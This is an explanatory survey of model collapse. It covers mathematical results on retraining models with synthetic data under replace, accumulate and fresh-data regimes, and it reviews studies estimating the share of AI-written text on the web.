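$$\text{error after } T \text{ rounds}=A\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{T^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}A\approx 1.64\,A.$$

The sum never reaches $\pi^2/6$, even if the loop runs forever and the real share of the data shrinks towards zero.

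The growing synthetic-only set falls in between. Round $i$ has $i$ times as many samples as the first, which divides its expected squared error by $i$. The total is $A(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T)$, which grows without limit, about as fast as the logarithm of $T$.

With a noise variance of 1, 100 features and 1,101 samples, $A$ is $100/1{,}000=0.1$, and the errors are:

| Rounds | Replace | Growing synthetic-only set | Accumulate |
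|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

*Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound, with the same constant, to logistic regression and to exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the bell curve, the binomial and the Poisson. The paper expresses the bound as efficiency, meaning the share of the original real data with which the same method would be equally accurate. Under accumulate, that share is at least 61% in every round, while under replace it is only 10% for the tenth model. These figures hold in the limit of very large samples, with the number of rounds fixed.

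Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, calculated the exact limits for a single bell curve at any sample size. With 100 samples a round and an original variance of 1, the average fitted variance settles at 0.984 when the old data is kept, and the expected squared error of the mean settles at 0.016 instead of growing without limit.

### Bounded error is not improvement

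In the worked example, the first model has an error of 0.1 and the tenth 0.155. A developer would have done better to keep the first model and discard all the synthetic labels. If people had labelled the same total of 11,010 examples, each with new features, the error would have been about 0.009. The theorem limits how much the synthetic data can increase this error, but the model gains nothing from them.

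The bound also depends on errors being as likely to point one way as another. Suppose a flaw in the training method shifts every estimate by the same small amount, $b$. Under accumulate, round $i$ adds a shift of $b/i$, and the sum $b(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$ grows without limit. The total shift would grow slowly, reaching $7.5b$ after 1,000 rounds, compared with $1{,}000b$ under replace. Image generators have such flaws. The cross-hatched pattern in the faces that Alemohammad and colleagues generated grew stronger every round.

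Linear regression also leaves out much of what a generative model does. In the proof, only the labels are synthetic and the features stay real, so no part of the input distribution can disappear. The proof also requires more examples than features. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies the opposite case, using a dataset of 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Analysts of such data usually select the most relevant variables before fitting a model. Accumulation protects this selection only while the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If synthetic labels have reversed that ranking, adding more data cannot restore it.

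### Conditions that accumulation needs

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) asked how general the protection is. They studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable and is also the principle behind pretraining a language model. They allowed the real share of the data to shrink towards zero, whereas Dey and Donoho had fixed the number of rounds and let the sample grow, which kept that share from falling below a fixed level.

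They proved that the error stays small if the family of models meets three kinds of condition:

- *Regularity.* Different parameters give different distributions, and changing the parameters never makes a possible outcome impossible.
- *Smoothness.* Near the true parameters, a small change in the parameters changes the log-probabilities only gradually.
- *Information.* The data pin down every parameter. In technical terms, the Fisher information matrix has no eigenvalue close to zero.

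Under these conditions, for $T$ rounds, $d$ parameters and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$n\ \ge\ c\,(\log T+1)^2\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{7dT}{\delta}\right)$$

samples a round, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the family. The distance from the true parameters is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log(4d/\delta)/n}$, regardless of how many rounds have passed. Going from a thousand rounds to a million requires less than 16 times as many samples. Without any real data, the sample size has to grow faster than the number of rounds, as Xu and colleagues showed, so it would have to rise more than a thousandfold. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the resulting computing and storage costs as a prohibitive barrier.

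Barzilai and Shamir also constructed families of models for which accumulation fails, although maximum likelihood works well on real data alone. In one, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the models can also place some probability between 2 and 3, partly in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as that probability grows. The largest of $n$ real samples falls slightly short of 1, and because of how the family ties its parameters together, the best fit places a probability of about $1/(4n)$ between 2 and 3. This first model is almost perfect, but when it generates $n$ samples, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The next fit can then make that sample very probable by putting a narrow spike on it, which requires moving a substantial part of the distribution into a region with no real data. The second model is then badly wrong, even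 though all the original data are still in the training set.

That family has to be chosen to fit the sample size $n$. Another construction gives a single family that fails for every $n$, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$.

Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and attribute the failure to the lack of smoothness. They argue that neural networks satisfy most of the theorem's conditions at least approximately, since a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero and common training techniques keep the parameters bounded. The information condition is harder to accept for large networks, whose parameters can usually change in many directions with almost no effect on the output. The theorem therefore suggests that collapse under accumulation is less likely for language models, but it does not rule it out.

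### Accumulating on a fixed training budget

When data accumulate, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues consider this as questionable as replacing the old data, because computing power may not keep up with the supply of synthetic data. They therefore tested a regime in which all data are kept but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of them.

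They first confirmed the earlier results in new settings. In the largest test, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers. Loss climbed over ten rounds when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

They then tried the fixed budget on five tasks: fitting bell curves, estimating smooth densities from points, linear regression, fine-tuning Gemma 2 and pretraining on TinyStories. On every task the test loss ended up between the losses for replace and accumulate. In the abstract they describe this as slow and gradual degradation, but in the main text they report that the loss typically levels off. Dey and Donoho simulated the same regime a million times for an estimate of a bell curve's centre. After 100 rounds the error seemed to have stabilised above the level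 for accumulate, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing or was still growing slowly. A plateau would make sense because, although a model trained on a small random sample is noisier, its output still makes up only a $1/i$ share of the pool in round $i$.

Kazdan and colleagues also examined whether the amount of real data matters more than its share of the mixture. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. The number of real examples, suitably transformed, explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the real share explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding around 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did. The small mixtures may have benefited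 partly because the synthetic examples came from a model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, so they could carry information from real examples that a small mixture left out.

### One curve, two conclusions

The bounded-error proof also bears on the face-generator curve that Alemohammad and colleagues read as collapse and Gerstgrasser and colleagues as a plateau. Schaeffer and colleagues trace that disagreement to definitions, but Alemohammad and colleagues also predicted that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". A plateau in the error does not support that prediction, although their measures of quality and variety both fell. Their formal definition of the condition requires the expected distance to grow with the number of rounds. But the curve covers only about six rounds. An error that grew without limit, like the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, would rise by only 7% between the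 fifth round and the sixth, which is hard to distinguish from a plateau. The curve shows that keeping the photographs greatly slowed the damage, but it is too short to establish that the error has a limit.

### Would anyone discard the old data?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replace, the regime behind the most alarming results, does not resemble the way laboratories work. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They list five trends in pretraining that they think experiments should match:

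- computing power is increasing: Meta used about 2,000 processors for its first Llama model and 16,000 for Llama 3;
- datasets are growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3;
- data quality is improving, through better filters and better models;
- synthetic data accumulate alongside real data;
- the real share is falling, though not necessarily to zero.

Weighing published results by how well they fit these conditions, they conclude that test loss will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

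They also argue that if each model simply copies the word frequencies in a sample from its predecessor, the number of rounds until only one word remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how varied it was. They estimate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

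However, Suresh and colleagues found that rare words disappear long before that. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some rare cases and some whole clusters of real data to be lost, although they cannot say how many or how quickly. They know of no work that connects the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any measure other than test loss.

Limiting how much text each model trains on makes the loss of rare cases more likely, even if nobody deletes anything. Suppose every round adds as much text as the original corpus contained, and each model trains on a random sample of that size. Once the pool holds 100 such batches, each original document has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If three original documents mention a fact, there is a 97% chance that the next model trains on none of them. It can then learn the fact only if earlier models repeated it in their output.

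A laboratory can choose its sample instead of drawing it at random. Kazdan and colleagues call their set-up pessimistic because developers filter their data heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text from before model output spread, which they could use more often than newer pages. That would preserve rare facts that people had recorded by then. A laboratory still depends on recent pages, which mix human and model text, for anything people have written about only since.

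## Mixing in new human data that nobody has labelled

Keeping the old data limits the damage, but in the bounded-error proof no later model was more accurate than the first, because no new information entered the loop. A developer who crawls the web again gets new information, since people keep writing, but their new pages are mixed with pages that models wrote. Earlier theories of such fresh data assumed either that the old data was discarded or that the developer could tell real samples from synthetic ones. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, dropped both assumptions and worked out exactly when a loop that pools everything without labels still converges to the truth.

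### A condition for convergence

Turgeman and Tirer return to the bell curve, in any number of dimensions. The first round has only real samples. In later rounds, each new sample comes from either the latest fitted curve or the real distribution, with a set probability. The learner adds the new samples to those from earlier rounds and refits the mean and the covariance (the spread in every direction) to all of them, treating real and generated samples alike.

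Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch in round $t$, and let $w_t$ be the batch's weight, meaning the fraction of the enlarged pool that it makes up. The fitted curve converges to the real one exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t=\infty.$$

We multiply each batch's real share by the batch's weight in the pool and add up the products over all rounds. If the total grows without limit, the error goes to zero, and both the mean and the covariance converge. If the total is finite, the error stays above some positive level, and neither converges.

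The mean shows why. Suppose the pool's mean is too high by $\delta$. On average the synthetic samples repeat that error and the real ones do not, so the new batch is too high by $(1-r_t)\,\delta$. Averaging it into the pool leaves an error of

$$(1-w_t)\,\delta+w_t(1-r_t)\,\delta=(1-r_t w_t)\,\delta,$$

plus some new sampling noise. Each round thus removes a fraction $r_t w_t$ of the inherited error. Repeated removals bring the error down to zero only if those fractions add up to infinity.

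When all batches are the same size, $w_t$ is about $1/t$, and the outcome depends on how the real share changes:

- With a constant real share of 1%, the total is $0.01\,(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$, which is infinite, so the loop converges.
- With a real share that falls like $1/\log t$, the terms are $1/(t\log t)$. Their sum also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the loop still converges.
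- With a real share that falls like $1/t$, the terms are $1/t^2$ and add up to only $\pi^2/6$, so the loop does not converge.

Real data can therefore keep arriving forever and still be too diluted to bring the error to zero. Turgeman and Tirer simulated 100,000 rounds, starting from 20 real samples and adding batches of 10 with a real share of $1/\sqrt t$. About 6,300 more real samples entered the pool, more than 300 times the original number, yet the error approached a limit above zero. With larger batches, a smaller real share can be enough. If every batch is as big as the whole existing pool, it always makes up half of the enlarged pool, and even a real share that falls like $1/t$ is enough.

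### How long convergence takes

A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is of little use to a developer who will train ten models. Turgeman and Tirer therefore also derived the speed of convergence, for equal batches with a constant real share $r$. As the pool size $N$ grows, the expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

$$\begin{cases} 1/N & \text{if } r>\tfrac12,\\ (\ln N)/N & \text{if } r=\tfrac12,\\ 1/N^{2r} & \text{if } r<\tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

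The break occurs at one half because two errors shrink at the same rate there. Sampling noise averages out like $1/N$, as it would with purely real data, and inherited error shrinks like $1/N^{2r}$. Once synthetic samples are the majority of each batch, inherited error shrinks more slowly and so dominates.

The table applies this to a loop that starts with 20 real samples and adds 10 samples a round until the pool holds a million. The last column, calculated from the recursion behind the theorem, gives the number of real samples that alone would estimate the mean equally well.

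| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth of the pool that halves the squared error | Real samples among the million | Equivalent number of purely real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 35% | 2 times | 650,000 | about 300,000 |
| 90% | 32 times | 100,000 | about 85 |
| 99% | about $10^{15}$ times | 10,000 | about 14 |

When 35% of the samples are synthetic, they reduce the pool's value by a constant factor, and removing them would roughly double that value. At 90%, removing them would multiply it by more than a thousand. At 99%, a million samples give a worse estimate than the original 20 did, even though the loop is certain to converge. Whether more than half of the web's new text is synthetic therefore matters more than whether people still write some of it.

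When the synthetic share is high, the error rises before it falls. In this set-up, it peaks at 25% above its starting level when the share is 90%, and at 62% above when the share is 99%. With no fresh data, it rises by 74% and stays there. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the error never more than doubles, whatever the synthetic share. A developer who watched only the first few rounds could hardly tell whether the error would later fall.

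The theorem on speed covers only the mean, although the covariance followed the same pattern in simulations. The whole analysis also assumes that the real distribution never changes, but human writing does, and people who read a lot of model output may start to write like it.

### The same loop with photographs

Turgeman and Tirer then ran the loop with diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The first model trained on 5,000 photographs. In each of eight more rounds they added 5,000 images, of which a fixed share was synthetic, and trained the next model on the whole pool without labels. They scored the models by FID against real test photographs, where lower is better:

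| Synthetic share of each new batch | Pool of 5,000 | Pool of 15,000 | Pool of 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 33.8 | 27.0 | above 27 |
| 100% | 33.8 | – | 39.7 |

Much of this fits the theory. Every loop with fresh photographs improved on its first model. The run with 25% synthetic images stayed roughly 3 to 4 points behind the run with none, as expected if a synthetic minority worsens results by only a constant factor. When all new images were synthetic, the models got worse, but the decline slowed over the last rounds.

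The run with 75% fits less well. It should have kept improving slowly, but it stopped improving after the pool reached 15,000 images. Training on only the 15,000 real photographs in the final pool would have given an FID of 13.8. Turgeman and Tirer suspect that their simple training method or small model is the cause. This was also the only run in which they started each model from its predecessor's weights, which they did from the fourth round on, and they trained each sequence only once.

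They also had an advantage that the theory rules out, because they decided when to stop training each model by comparing its output with 5,000 photographs they knew to be real. A developer with only unlabelled crawls would have to find such a set, most easily in an archive from before model output became common.

### Flaws that fresh data cannot average away

A systematic flaw in training could also explain the stall. In the bell-curve loop, the fitted mean errs equally often in either direction. Suppose instead that every model's output is shifted by a small amount $b$ from the pool it trained on. With a constant real share $r$, the pool stops moving when its own error $e$ equals the average error of a new batch:

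$$e=(1-r)(e+b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e+b=\frac{b}{r}.$$

The left side of the second equation is the error of the model's output. It settles at 1.3 times the flaw when a quarter of each batch is synthetic, 4 times when three quarters are, and 10 times when 90% is. New human data limits the shift but does not remove it, however many rounds go by. Without that data, the shift would keep growing slowly forever, as in the earlier example of accumulation.

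In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied this kind of amplification, focusing on social biases such as gender stereotypes. They looked at image classification, labelling who does what in a picture, and text generation. Biases stayed most stable when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data.

Suppose, for example, that two thirds of the human captions for pictures of people cooking mention a woman. A captioning model that samples from the frequencies it has learned will keep that ratio, but one that always picks the most likely word will write "woman" every time. If the second model writes 90% of each new batch and people write the other 10%, the share of captions in the pool that mention a woman will rise towards 97% rather than return to two thirds.

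For more general models, the guarantees are more limited. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that repeated retraining on real and synthetic data can be stable. Turgeman and Tirer point out that the proof requires a first model that is already close to the real distribution and a large enough share of real data. The proof also uses a fixed set of real data, with no new data added between rounds of training.

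Discarding the old pool changes the outcome again. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, the 2026 study in which distributions spread out at a 90% synthetic share, retrains on a new mixture each round. For a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, refitted to a new mixture of $n$ samples each time, the expected squared error of the mean levels off at about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,(1-s^2)},$$

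where $s$ is the synthetic share. At 90%, that is 5.3 times the error of a single fit to $n$ real samples. The error neither explodes nor vanishes. Fresh data prevents runaway drift in this regime, but the estimate only goes on improving if the developer also keeps the old samples.

### One outside data point in every round

How little fresh data would be enough to stop a collapse if the developer discards everything else? Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, answered this for exponential families, and *Physical Review Letters* published a version of the work in 2026. In these models, the probability of an outcome $x$ depends on a list of measured features $\phi_a(x)$, each with an adjustable weight $\theta_a$:

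$$f(x)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\,\phi_a(x)\Big).$$

They first showed that a loop with only synthetic data always collapses if the features are bounded and the developer fits by maximum likelihood. This fit chooses weights that make the model's average for each feature equal the sample's average. The next sample's average will differ from that value by chance, but its expected value is the same. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A bounded martingale must eventually settle, and this one can settle only when all samples have the same feature values, because otherwise chance would keep moving the average.

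In the simplest case, we estimate a coin's probability of heads from 1,000 flips, simulate 1,000 flips with that probability, estimate again and repeat. As with the copied word frequencies, only one outcome eventually remains, and the estimate stays at 0 or 1 from then on. Jangjoo and colleagues add that the expected entropy, a measure of variety, falls each round by roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. Larger models therefore lose variety faster on the same amount of data.

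They then added $m$ samples from the real distribution $q$ to the synthetic ones in every round. If the number of synthetic samples is large, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the real one. The number of synthetic samples does not appear in the formula. A single real sample a round can therefore keep the model from collapsing even when a million synthetic samples surround it. That is surprising, because in ordinary statistics one extra point among a million makes no difference.

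However, the same formula shows how poor the surviving model can be. Its parameters keep fluctuating, about as widely as estimates from $2m$ real samples would. If one real flip of a fair coin is added to each round's simulated flips, the estimated probability of heads no longer gets stuck at 0 or 1, so the loop has not collapsed. But for $m=1$ the formula gives a flat distribution, so in the long run the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 real flips in every round, it would typically be within 3 or 4 percentage points of one half.

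Rare events fare worse. Jangjoo and colleagues also solved the case of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts. If an event occurs 0.1 times per document on average and one real document enters each round, their solution implies that the model's estimate of that average is below 0.01 about half the time. The model never loses the event permanently, but it rarely produces it for long stretches.

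The outside data also has to vary. If every round reuses the same real flip, which landed heads, the loop still ends with a coin that always lands heads. A prior, an assumption about plausible parameters that the developer builds into the fit, can also prevent collapse. But with a prior and no outside data, the long-run distribution of the parameters is proportional to the square of the prior and does not depend on the data the loop began with. In the Poisson case, the prior the researchers tried did not stop the collapse.

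Public accounts tended to treat a model that has not collapsed as one that works. King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), defines collapse as a model ceasing to provide accurate results and reports that one outside data point prevents this "in all cases". Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, wrote on the technology site Tom's Guide that tiny amounts of human data may prevent AI from degrading itself. The preprint is more careful than the press release, stating that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the institute in Trieste where Marsili works, does mention that the models differ from realistic neural networks. According to King's College London, the researchers have evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann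 machines, a simple type of neural network.

If all the old flips were kept, the estimate would instead converge to one half, since Turgeman and Tirer's criterion requires only a constant share of real data. But with one real flip in every thousand, halving the squared error would take $2^{500}$ times as much data.

### Models that learn from one another

In the setups described so far, each model trains on its own predecessors' output. But text on the web comes from many different models, and a laboratory may never train on much of its own models' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. A source is stable if it never changes, as with human data or a model that nobody retrains.

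A model collapses here if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A retrained model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source, and so does every model that its output reaches, directly or through other models.

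Suppose models A, B and C train only on one another's output, while D trains on human data and on text from C. A, B and C collapse because no human data reaches them. D also collapses, even if most of its data comes from people, because C's error grows without limit and D copies a fixed fraction of it. In the single-model loops, a constant supply of human data was enough to prevent collapse.

The error D inherits from C may be small. If a tenth of D's data comes from C, D's squared error includes about a hundredth of C's. If C's squared error grew each round by as much as one fresh fit would add, it would take about 100 rounds to add that much to D's. Under the theorem, some models eventually fail and others don't, but the difference might not show within ten rounds of the loop.

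Adding one link to a network, so that one more model trains on another's output, can make errors grow in every model. In one example, a frozen model helps to train a second model, these two help to train three others, and one of the three also trains on human data. With linear regression, 1,000 samples per link and 50 rounds, every model's error stayed below 5 times the benchmark. When the first model was instead allowed to retrain on the second one's output, those two trained only on each other's output, and their errors spread to the rest. The largest error exceeded 80 times the benchmark by the end. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, with FID levelling off in the first network and rising in the second.

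No major laboratory trains without any human data, so a group of models fully cut off from it is an extreme case. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give every model its own permanent source of real data and ask whether the network is still stable. They extend the approach of Bertrand and colleagues from one model to many. A small error in one model passes into the next, which may amplify or damp it, depending on the share of synthetic data in its training and how sensitive that training is. If an error can grow as it travels around any one circle of models, their guarantee of stability fails, even if all the other circles damp errors. Like the result for one model, the guarantee applies only near an equilibrium, and Wei and colleagues assume that one exists.

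One experiment tested four image generators on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning each on 10,000 images every round. FID got worse as the synthetic share rose, however the models were connected. Neither the layout of the connections nor their overall strength was enough to predict how much worse it got.

A model can also benefit from training on other models' output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350M on separate private datasets, one of school mathematics problems and two of science questions. Over 15 rounds, the models retrained on mixtures of their original data and text generated by all three. With no synthetic text, each model did badly on subjects outside its own data. When half the mixture was synthetic, one model's loss on another's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching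 the model originally trained on that subject. The synthetic text had carried information from human data that the receiving model had never seen.

The drawback was that the models became more alike. Wei and colleagues calculated how much models can converge when they start from different real data. If every model draws equally on the output of all of them, each model's average output combines the average of its own real data with an average common to all the models. The remaining differences between models are proportional to the share of real data in training, and the variance between them is proportional to the square of that share. When half the data is synthetic, a quarter of the original variance between the models remains. When 90% is synthetic, 1% remains.

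In Wei and colleagues' experiment, one image generator trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories and the others on two or three each, such as cats and deer. The more densely the researchers connected the generators, the faster their outputs converged. Generators that trained only on their own output did not become more alike as the synthetic share rose, but the researchers attribute the remaining differences to instability, meaning that each model was going wrong in its own way.

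## How much of the web is now written by AI

When a developer keeps crawling the web, how fast errors shrink depends on how much of the new text people wrote. Researchers who ran detectors over large samples of pages have found AI-written shares between 10% and 50%. The estimates differ mainly because some researchers counted every page in an archive while others counted only recent pages, or only articles. Early forecasts were much higher. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

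### One page in ten, and one recent page in three

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 drawn at random from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. A free detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The researchers counted any page that scored at least 0.2, so their figures include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited heavily.

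In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 35% did. The share also depended on the type of web address:

| First half of | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
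| 2025 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

AI-written text has clearly increased on commercial sites. The government figures are based on too few flagged pages to show a trend, about nine out of 536 for 2025 and about five out of 669 for 2026.

### Detector errors, missing dates and page length

Hardly anyone was publishing model output in 2021, so the 1% of that year's pages that were flagged are almost certainly false positives. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, confirmed this by running a stronger detector, the commercial Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

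False positives matter most when real AI text is rare. In early 2023 they probably made up about two thirds of the flagged .com pages, but by July 2026 only about a tenth of all flagged pages. By then the detector's misses mattered more. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of human pages and catches a share $s$ of AI pages, the true AI share is

$$p=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{s-f}.$$

On one benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-generated texts. With $s$ at 72% and $f$ at 1%, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%, and its 35% becomes about 48%. The true catch rate on web pages is unknown and depends on how people use language models. The research group Epoch AI found that a commercial Pangram model caught all 297 passages written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% when a language model had imitated a particular author and 25% for imitations of scientific writing.

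The 35% figure has another weakness. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, which leaves at most about 1,500 in the July sample. The dated pages are also not a random selection, because news sites and blogs usually date their pages, while shops and company home pages often do not.

These percentages are shares of pages, not of text, and pages differ in length. Flagged pages that make up 10% of the total would hold about 5% of the words if they were half as long as the others on average, and about 18% if they were twice as long. A flagged page may also contain a good deal of human writing.

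Visokay and colleagues analysed a much larger sample, 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, and corrected for the detector's false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimate for English-language pages is 33%, more than three times Pew's figure from the same archive a month earlier.

Part of the gap comes from short pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of all captures, while Pew's sample included them. If short pages contain no AI text and the detector catches 72% of the AI pages among the longer ones, a true share of 33% among longer pages would produce a flagged share of 14% to 15% in a sample like Pew's. That is still above 10%, so something else must also differ.

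At the threshold Visokay and colleagues chose, the detector Open Pangram flagged as AI-written 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Their statistical model subtracts such errors, but the estimate then depends heavily on the model. They also added a second detector, Binoculars, which was little better than chance on web pages. Their range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the AI-written share across all languages therefore looks too narrow.

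### New sites and new articles

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new pages, using the Internet Archive's record of when it first saved each one. They drew a sample for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one page per site, and kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. By the first half of 2025, a commercial Pangram model classified up to 35% of these pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

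Taking one page per site gives a tiny blog the same weight as a newspaper with a million pages. This probably raised the result, because AI text is most common on obscure sites. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked 90% of sites, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 dated English articles and lists from Common Crawl through three commercial AI detectors and averaged the results. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were primarily AI-generated, and within two years, 48% were. The share has since stayed close to half and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

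Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. Because the true share is so close to 50%, an error of that size is enough to change whether AI or human articles appear to be the majority.

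Graphite included only pages with code that identifies them to search engines as articles. Publishers who want search traffic have a reason to add such code and to produce articles cheaply. Pew also scored forums, home pages and category pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between the two results to this difference.

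*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites instead of individual pages. Scoring 15 pages of English prose per site cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. AI text dominated 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The paper considers this a lower bound because its free detector misses text from the newest models.

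| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a snapshot | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |
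| Dolezal and colleagues | One page per newly archived English site | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |

### The stock of old pages and the flow of new ones

A snapshot of the web contains everything online at the time, including pages from 2005. AI text could appear only after generative models became available, so its share of a snapshot lags behind its share of newly published pages.

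Pew flagged 35% of recent pages as AI-written, but only 10% of all pages. If 1% of older pages are flagged by mistake, then roughly a quarter of the snapshot dates from after ChatGPT's release. This assumes that recent pages with a known date are typical of all recent pages.

The AI share of the stock can also keep growing after the AI share of the flow has levelled off. In a collection of 100 pages, 10 might be AI-written. If ten pages chosen at random vanish each year and ten new ones appear, half of them AI-written, the AI share rises to 14% after one year, about 18% after two and about 21% after three. Graphite's plateau is therefore compatible with the steep rise that Visokay and colleagues found. In their data, the AI share of the stock grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

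Pew's 35% and the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found measure different things, though Pew considers them broadly in line. Pew's figure is an average over pages dated between late 2022 and July 2026, while the other covers only new pages from the first half of 2025. Because the AI share of new pages started near zero, an average of 35% over the whole period implies a higher share among the latest pages, unless pages that carry a date contain more AI text than other pages.

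In Turgeman and Tirer's model, inherited error becomes the main problem once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. A laboratory that adds a complete snapshot of the web each round would be well below that level. If it adds only pages it has never seen before, its batches consist of newly published pages, and about half of new articles are already synthetic. The comparison is loose because the model doesn't account for pages that a person wrote and an AI edited.

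### From the crawl to the training set

Laboratories clean web snapshots before training on them. He and colleagues applied typical cleaning steps to 50.3 million pages that Common Crawl had labelled as English. Of these, 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text, 27% also passed a quality filter designed for training data, and 21% remained after they removed pages that mostly repeated others on the same site.

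Cleaning web data can raise the synthetic share, because it removes menus, link lists and fragments, while a model's output is usually fluent prose of adequate length. If 10% of pages were AI-written and a filter that ignored authorship kept 27% of all pages, the synthetic share could reach 37% at most, if every AI-written page survived.

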